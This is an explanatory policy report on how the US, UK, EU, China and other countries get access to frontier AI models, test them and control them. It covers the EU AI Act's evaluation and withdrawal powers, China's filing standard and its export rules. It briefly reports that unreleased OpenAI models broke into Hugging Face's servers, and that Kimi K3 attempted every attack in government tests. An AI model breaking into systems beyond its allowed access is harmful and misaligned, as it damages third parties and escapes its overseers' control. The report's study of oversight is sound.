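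|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed; the US had asked the companies to wait |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unconfirmed; the US had reportedly dropped its request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Autumn | Unconfirmed |

AISI did get some of these models later. Its October investigation used Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with the cyber classifiers off and with access to the models' full reasoning. Ordinary customers get neither, so AISI still worked closely with both companies. Testing after launch can improve the safeguards on a model already in use and help with the next one, but it cannot inform the decision to release the model being tested.

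The reported change of policy in Washington shows only that the companies were free to share the November models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra matter most here because ordinary customers can use both, so far more people could exploit a weakness in their safeguards than a weakness in Mythos 5.1.

A British law could require companies to submit a model to AISI before selling it in the United Kingdom, so that AISI's access would not depend on their goodwill. But the law would not override an American order restricting access. In June the US Commerce Department barred nearly all foreigners from accessing two Claude models, and a company under a similar order could not lawfully give its model to AISI's British staff. It would have to delay its British launch or leave the market, and British defenders would wait longer for the model while attackers elsewhere might already be using it.

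## The European Union's powers under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a frontier model, test it and order its withdrawal from sale. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a law written for AI that gives officials such powers. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It has since sent developers formal questions, but by early December it did not appear to have announced a compulsory test of any model.

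### A training run that crosses the threshold

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, the European Commission presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The main threshold in President Biden's reporting rule was ten times higher. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing, based on evidence such as its tested abilities, its number of users and the tools it can use. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves, but it was still 10^25 in the official text of July 2026.

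The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to whether it can break into a network, but the developer knows the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. Article 52 therefore requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

Suppose a company plans a language model with 200 billion parameters (the weights) and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. A common estimate of the computing required is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Here C is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25, almost twice the threshold.

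The company settles this plan and reserves its chips on 1 February 2027. Training starts on 1 March and runs at a steady speed for 90 days, so the model passes the threshold of 10^25 operations on day 50, 19 April. The company's notification is due by 15 February, before training begins, because it knew on 1 February that the model would pass the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that developers allocate computing well in advance and so can tell early whether a model will pass it.

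The company may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the proof. If it does not persuade the Commission, the stricter duties apply. Training ends on 29 May, and the company can launch in Europe on 1 July. The AI Act does not require government approval or testing before release.

### The developer's duties and the Code of Practice

The Act leaves routine testing to the developer. Under Article 55, a company with a systemic-risk model must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on its safeguards, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The company must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its servers from theft and intrusion. These duties also cover open-weight models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

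Phrases like "state of the art" leave open how many tests a company should run and when it should report them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, fills in much of this detail. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model around its launch, describing the risks they found and what they did about them. They also use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. In the example, the AI Office would get the report around 1 July, so its staff might still be reading it when the public began using the model.

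The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The more than 180 signatories that the Commission announced in July 2026 signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

A company that has not signed the Code has the same legal duties as one that has, and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Christoph notes that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. Signing may also lower a later fine, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

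### Documents, tests and withdrawal

The Commission's mildest power, set out in Article 91, is to demand the records that the Act requires a developer to keep, along with any further information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must give a deadline and state the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office may test the model itself under Article 92. It may also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives.

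*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, sets out how much access the testers can demand. This includes the model's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on, and can extend to every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the test. The European Commission can also make the company switch off its logs so that its staff cannot learn the test questions from them. On paper, this goes well beyond the access that OpenAI and Anthropic described giving CAISI and AISI in 2025.

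The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin.

After a test, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses a request can be fined. A developer may instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

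Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. Christoph also describes a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the same 3% ceiling to every breach. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

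These steps take time, so the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. These measures may include keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

The Commission can therefore block a launch even though developers do not need its approval. But it cannot issue an interim order on the basis of danger alone. If a company had tested its model properly, reported the results and taken reasonable precautions, the Commission might struggle to show an infringement, even if the results were worrying. It would then have to use the slower procedure in Article 93. A developer might also challenge the interim power itself, because the Commission created it in a procedural regulation and Articles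 91 to 93 do not mention it.

None of these powers could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### The first four months of enforcement

Nine days before enforcement began, the EU published amendments to the Act, after months of complaints that it was hard to carry out. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises the changes, which postponed the rules for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring until December 2027. The Commission's updated text shows no amendments to the articles on classifying systemic-risk models, notifying the Commission, investigating developers or fining them.

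The amendments made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For example, the office would supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT as well as the model behind it.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office now expected companies to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions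 about their duties under Article 55.

The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It appointed Professor Abate, who researches the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, as lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These steps prepare for testing. To test a model for compliance, the office must first find the developer's documents insufficient, which could explain part of the wait. It does not have to meet that condition when it investigates a systemic risk, so it could already have tested a model on that ground.

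Staffing is a more obvious constraint. The evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, AISI had more than 100 technical staff, although it had no laws to enforce. A report by Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. The amended Act promises the office "adequate" people and money, according to the European Parliament, but gives no figure for either.

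Contractors could supply some of the missing skills. The European Commission says the office has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, and that one part of the contract covers tests of AI agents. But the office's staff would still have to choose the tests, judge the results and defend them against a developer's lawyers.

### Five months without Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Commission could not yet compel a developer to hand over a model, so European officials could only ask for access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, a Commission executive vice-president. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and wanted the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Mythos. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but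 the company declined, citing short notice.

OpenAI was quicker to cooperate and offered the Commission access to a new model that spring. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then pressed its rival, saying the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary once the AI Office's powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco at the end of May to ask in person for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Anthropic would let ENISA join Project Glasswing (*Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

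ENISA then waited another three months, partly because the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). The US order of 12 June, which cut off nearly all foreign users, must have made the talks harder. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

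By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI had already given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. ENISA also received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

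It is unclear whether any European bank got Mythos, because Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added to Glasswing in June.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by agreement. Only the Commission, not ENISA, has the power to compel access under the AI Act. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* therefore overstates the Act's role when it presents the tests as one of the first examples of the Act at work. If ENISA found something alarming, the AI Office might have to repeat the work, because Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92. It is also unclear how much ENISA could find, because neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which safeguards were on in ENISA's copy of Mythos 5.

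The prospect of compulsion may still have helped ENISA get the model, which it received less than six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Anthropic had known since the spring that the Commission might use those powers. But Anthropic made its offer two months before it faced any legal risk, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference.

### Models kept out of Europe or inside the company

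The Act regulates models that a developer places on the EU market. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company that sold a dangerous model only in the United States could therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over it.

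The law firm CMS considered this argument in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. The Act also applies when people in the EU use an AI system's output. CMS finds it unclear whether that would cover a model blocked in Europe by its developer but used elsewhere to attack European computers. CMS also says Anthropic could probably have relied on the exemption for research and testing, since Mythos was not on general sale.

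The Commission would have had a stronger case with Mythos 5, because it shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which went on sale worldwide in July. The Act regulates the underlying model, so the Commission could have argued that Mythos 5 was already on the European market as Fable 5. If it had ordered an evaluation of Fable 5 with the same access that Anthropic's employees have, its testers could presumably have switched off the safeguards.

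It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, exempts some purely internal uses but adds that systemic-risk models should always meet the relevant obligations. Two of the Act's binding articles also support covering systemic-risk models that are used only internally. Developers have to notify the Commission while a model is still in development, and the risks they must assess under Article 55 include those that arise from development. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development, and a recital can help a court interpret the law but cannot override it.

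In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers. If the Act covered those models, OpenAI had to report the incident to the AI Office without undue delay; otherwise, the Commission depended on whatever the company chose to publish. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

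### Too slow or too burdensome

Benifei wants the AI Office to use its powers more boldly. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, was harsher. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, it called Europe's response to the attack "silence". In July the Commission could not yet fine anyone, but it could have commented on the attack or asked OpenAI for an account of it. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

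Christoph ranks the powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI and has few complaints about them, but he worries about whether the office has the staff and the will to use them. His closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect. The early cases produced no fines in the first year, but Christoph thinks they still changed how platforms behaved. This comparison may be too optimistic for AI, because a developer may replace the model under investigation two or three times in a year, while a social network stays much the same.

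Other critics think the Act already asks too much of companies. The Next Web reports that the Commission agreed to cut back parts of it over concerns about competitiveness, and that the US government increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue. The 2026 amendments addressed some of these complaints, but mainly for companies that use AI in sensitive areas.

The duties on systemic-risk models look manageable for the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic already test their models for dangerous abilities and publish safety reports. A smaller European developer has less revenue to pay for evaluations and outside experts, and could face the same duties for a model well behind the frontier. If the threshold stays at 10^25 while computing gets cheaper, more of these smaller companies' models will cross it. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, which would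 spare those companies the duties and let its 36 evaluators concentrate on the strongest models.

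## China's registration of AI services before launch

China, unlike the United States and the United Kingdom, requires companies to complete a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public. The review dates from 2023 and is mainly meant to control the content models produce. By 31 October 2026 companies had completed it for 1,245 generative AI services, according to a notice from the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The published test counts political, discriminatory and otherwise unlawful answers, but does not measure whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a weapon.

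### From self-assessment to filing number

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use. Under Article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits almost any public chatbot. The article gives little detail on how officials should review a model, and the cyberspace offices have worked out most of that procedure in practice.

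A company with its own model first assesses it or hires someone to do so. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* made providers responsible for this assessment in 2024, and a national standard based on that document now sets the details. The company sends its results to the cyberspace office of its province, along with information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national regulator, which does its own review and issues a filing number.

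Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model go through an easier process, registering with the local cyberspace office. They had registered 955 apps and features by the end of October. In both cases, the app must display the model's name and number.

Formally, companies notify the government by filing and do not need its permission. In practice, they wait for a filing number before launching, because officials can order an unfiled service to suspend. American critics accuse the Trump administration of running an unofficial licensing system. The Chinese procedure comes closer to that description, although it has a written legal basis and the government publishes a list of services that have completed it.

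The regulator's notices do not give application dates, so official figures do not show how long companies wait. Chinese consultants who prepare filings usually quote several months. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that officials had come to the company's office to run the audit. The employee said the company failed the first time without learning exactly why, passed the second time, and spent months on the whole process.

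The pace has picked up since the summer. The total stood at 988 at the end of June, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a financial news report, so companies completed 257 filings in the next four months. In September and October the regulator finished about 15 a week, far more than CAISI does, so the Chinese process is evidently more standardised than CAISI's expert probing.

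### Two thousand questions

GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out the test. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks. Eight involve content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

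| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A company preparing a Chinese-language text chatbot needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it must update at least once a month. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks (850 in all) and at least 20 for each of the other 14 (280 in all). Those minimums total 1,130, so the company can choose how to spread the other 870.

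Assessors then draw 1,000 questions and read the model's answers. The model fails if more than 100 answers contain a listed risk. Software repeats the check on another sample of at least 1,000. In the refusal tests, the model must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 harmless ones.

The limit on unnecessary refusals prevents a company from passing by training its chatbot to avoid politics altogether. The "harmless" bank has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, so the chatbot has to produce acceptable answers on these subjects.

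The body of the standard requires the 90% mark, but the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the others. The whole standard is only recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, but it was written to support filing and official testing, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore any of it.

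The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Read literally, this means a company cannot reach the 90% threshold by filtering the output of a model that would otherwise fall short. The company must also check its training data, and may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

More than 30 organisations helped draft the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

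### Hacking and biology

None of the 31 risks is about a model's ability to hack or to help with biological weapons. A few are broad enough to cover some dangerous answers. For example, an assessor could count working instructions for a virus as a danger to national security or to someone's health. But counting bad answers would not show how much a model could help an attacker. The standard has no equivalent of AISI's simulated networks or its comparisons between novices and experts. It also does not require testing a version of the model without safeguards, so a model that is good at hacking could pass by refusing to help.

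The pass marks would also be too lenient for questions about weapons. One offensive answer in twenty may be tolerable in a chatbot that millions of people use, but an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker would do better than this by changing the question after each refusal.

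Updates are another gap. The standard calls for a company to repeat its own assessment after an important update but does not mention a new government test. The regulator recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October. Some companies may file a new version as a new service, but it seems unlikely that companies resubmit every significant update to officials.

Version 2.0 of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, which National Technical Committee 260 published in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of advanced systems. The framework is guidance, and a company does not lose its filing for ignoring it. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commit the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks but set no test or threshold for frontier models.

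China also has researchers who can do this work. The China AI Safety and Development Association began in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to bodies such as AISI. It coordinates and represents its member institutions but has no legal right to access a company's unreleased model.

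In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reported tests of Chinese and foreign models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, deception and several other risks. For each risk, the researchers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for a danger they considered intolerable. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for hacking. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models had reached the yellow line in biology and chemistry. CAISI and AISI test for similar risks. The Shanghai results predate Mythos, and no rule requires a company to wait for such a test before launching a model.

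The regulator has extended its filings to new kinds of product. Its latest notice separately counts three services that run on phones and one that imitates human companionship. It has no separate category for models with dangerous capabilities. Chinese security agencies may test for these capabilities in secret, as the National Security Agency does in the United States, but there is no public evidence either way.

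### Releasing the weights

The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public in China, so a company does not have to file just because it publishes a model's weights. DeepSeek is distributing software when it posts a model for anyone to download, but it has to file if it offers the same model to Chinese users in a chatbot. Any other company that builds a public chatbot in China on the downloaded weights has to file too.

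A model's weights can be public before Chinese officials have reviewed any service that uses it. The review still gives the government control over which chatbots people in China use, because the companies that run them have offices there and can lose permission to operate. It does not protect against private copies of the model, which also limit what other governments can achieve by restricting their own models.

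Since 16 October 2026 some open releases have needed a different kind of registration, with the commerce ministry.

### The October export rules

Beijing had been considering tighter control over its best models for some months. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed restrictions on overseas access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They had also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported that the commerce ministry led the talks and described options ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials had not yet decided on any measures.

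A milder proposal followed on 16 October, when the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. The list, translated as the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (MOFCOM and MOST, 2025), has two parts. Companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, but they may export restricted ones after a review.

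Two of the additions concern hacking. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry said the first could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that models such as Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could add to cyberattacks, and had prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

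It is unclear how far the prohibition would reach, because most strong coding models can write some malicious code. Prohibiting the export of every such model would end exports of Chinese frontier models, which is plainly not the officials' aim. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export. A narrower reading would cover only tools built for attack and allow the export of general-purpose models with the same skill.

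Other parts of the draft depend on a model's training data or use. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state media outlet Global Times, says the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and central government work. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that models trained on "important data", a lower class, would go on the restricted list whatever their size. These rules protect Chinese secrets, so they would not cover a model that had learned biology from published papers, however dangerous its answers were.

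Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. The ministry does not count this as an export, because the technology stays in China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. In June, the US Commerce Department took the opposite view and treated remote use of Claude by foreigners as an export. The Chinese rule is easier to apply and better for sales, but it would let a foreign attacker use a restricted model to look for software flaws.

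Open releases would also get automatic licences, and technology that is already public would fall outside the controls. An automatic licence leaves little time for a safety test. The ministry's phrase for the process means roughly "declare and export at once".

Companies already have to register before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad, although the list is still a draft. On the form, companies state who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price. The main items the ministry lists do not include results from tests of the model's abilities. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". As *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the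 approval concerned future transfers of the technology. Neither company had confirmed the announcement when reporters first asked.

Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries did not appear to have published a final list by early December. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, says officials had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft and would remove technologies from the list as they became outdated. Beijing has therefore gained a way to monitor exports of its strongest models and perhaps later to stop them, but it has not publicly barred foreigners from using the models.

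### Could the same offices test for hacking?

China already has much of what American reformers want from Congress. Companies must submit their services, officials in every province know how to process them, and the regulator can keep a chatbot off the market without proving that it is dangerous. China could probably add hacking or biological risks to the national standard without a new law, since Article 17 already requires a security assessment. The Shanghai laboratory and its partners could supply some of the tests. On this view, China could have compulsory frontier testing sooner than the United States, where even the voluntary review depends on an executive order that the next president could cancel.

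The case against this view is that the existing offices have practised a different skill. An official who can recognise a forbidden answer about history cannot necessarily tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work. To test a model's hacking ability, the regulator would need equipment, specialists and model access like AISI's. It would also have to start earlier, because a chatbot review comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights, and it misses models that a company uses only internally.

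Moonshot AI operates in China, where review is compulsory, but the safeguards on its Kimi K3 model did not stop the model from attempting any of the attacks in CAISI and AISI's July tests. Those tests do not show what Chinese officials had examined, and Moonshot's public chatbot may have had extra filters. Still, the results fit the second view better. China has the legal power to make frontier testing compulsory, but under its published rules it uses that power to check what chatbots say to the Chinese public.

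## Other countries and the network of testing institutes

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India and Australia have all set up public bodies to test advanced AI, although most of the models that worry them come from American or Chinese companies. None of the six appears to have published results from testing a frontier model before its release. South Korea has gone further than the others in legislation. Its AI Basic Act has set safety requirements for the largest models since January 2026, but by June no model had been subject to them.

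### Six institutes

| Country | Testing body | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, opened February 2024 | Government decision |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, opened November 2024 | AI Basic Act, Article 12 |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, based at a university research centre since 2024 | Government designation |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, opened November 2024 | Government programme |
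| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced January 2025 | Government programme |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | Government decision |

Five of these bodies, like CAISI, exist because a government decided to create them, and cannot make a developer hand over a model. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that calls on companies to cooperate but sets no penalties. A Canadian bill that would have regulated high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025, and Australia dropped its plan for mandatory safety rules at the end of 2025.

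The institutes depend on agreements with developers. On 17 June 2026, South Korea's institute became the fourth to sign one with OpenAI, after those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, according to Prokerala's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The two sides will share methods for testing dangerous abilities and work on tests that reflect Korean language and society. As reported, the agreement does not promise the institute access to models before their release.

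A smaller institute can probably add most by testing models in languages other than English. CAISI and AISI already have the equipment to measure how well a model hacks. But a safeguard that detects a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in Korean or Malay, and American testers are less likely to notice.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it concerns the labelling of AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending. Article 32 covers the largest models. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the government's decree limits the article to models that meet all three of these conditions: training took at least 10^26 operations in total, the model uses cutting-edge technology, and it is likely to have a widespread and significant effect on fundamental rights.

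South Korea's computing threshold is the same as the one in President Biden's reporting rule and ten times the EU's. The example model that crossed the EU's threshold would need more than five times as much computing to reach South Korea's.

No model met the threshold when the science ministry set out its plans for the decree in September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The newspaper Electronic Times reported that this was also true in June 2026 (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). This is surprising, because outside researchers had estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took several times 10^26 operations. Officials may have thought the largest models failed one of the other conditions. They may also have lacked the figures, since developers seldom publish how much computing they use. 박 notes that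 the government needs the developers' help to check.

A company whose model qualifies must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for managing them, and send the results to the science minister. The Act does not require the government to test the model or approve its release, so South Korean officials would read the developer's own account, much as the EU's AI Office reads reports from companies that signed its code.

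Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative to submit these results. The rule applies to a company with at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in revenue the year before, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of more than a million South Korean users a day.

### Inspections and the grace period

The Act lets the minister open a fact-finding investigation after learning of a suspected violation or receiving a complaint, according to Shin & Kim. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* adds that the minister can then order a company to correct the problem or suspend the activity. But unlike the European Commission's rules, the Act does not spell out a right of access to a model's weights and servers. Without that access, a ministry would struggle to check what a developer says about its model.

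South Korea's fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU's maximum is at least €15 million. Such a sum is negligible for OpenAI or Google, so an order to suspend a service is the only sanction likely to change what they do.

For now, the ministry is using even these powers sparingly. It has promised a grace period of at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest, and officials have said they may extend it (Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). During the grace period, the ministry will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes these as cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. An attack that shut down a hospital might qualify, but a worrying test result on a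 model that had not yet hurt anyone probably would not, even though testing before release is meant to find dangers before they cause harm.

Members of South Korea's National Assembly proposed nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. It would bring South Korea closer to the American review, in which the NSA director designates models, but a statute would authorise the South Korean designations. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Other bills would loosen the Act, for instance by exempting simple photo edits from labelling. In early August, seven of the nine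 bills were with the responsible committee and two were still open for public comment.

Money may be a tighter limit than the law. South Korea's science ministry's budget for 2027 includes more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure but less than 30 billion won, about $20 million, for AI safety and trust, according to figures from Lee Ju-hee, a member of the governing Democratic Party, reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). The safety and trust money is up to twice CAISI's whole budget, but it has to cover all the safety work the ministry funds.

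### A network that dropped the word "safety"

Five of the six countries belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of testing bodies that began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. Countries did not need an institute to join, because the network also admits "government mandated offices". Australia took part for a year before it announced its own institute.

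The founders described their institutes as technical organisations that would advance AI safety together. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government said the new name reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name no longer included "safety", which MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The American and British institutes had already dropped the word from their names that year, and the change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

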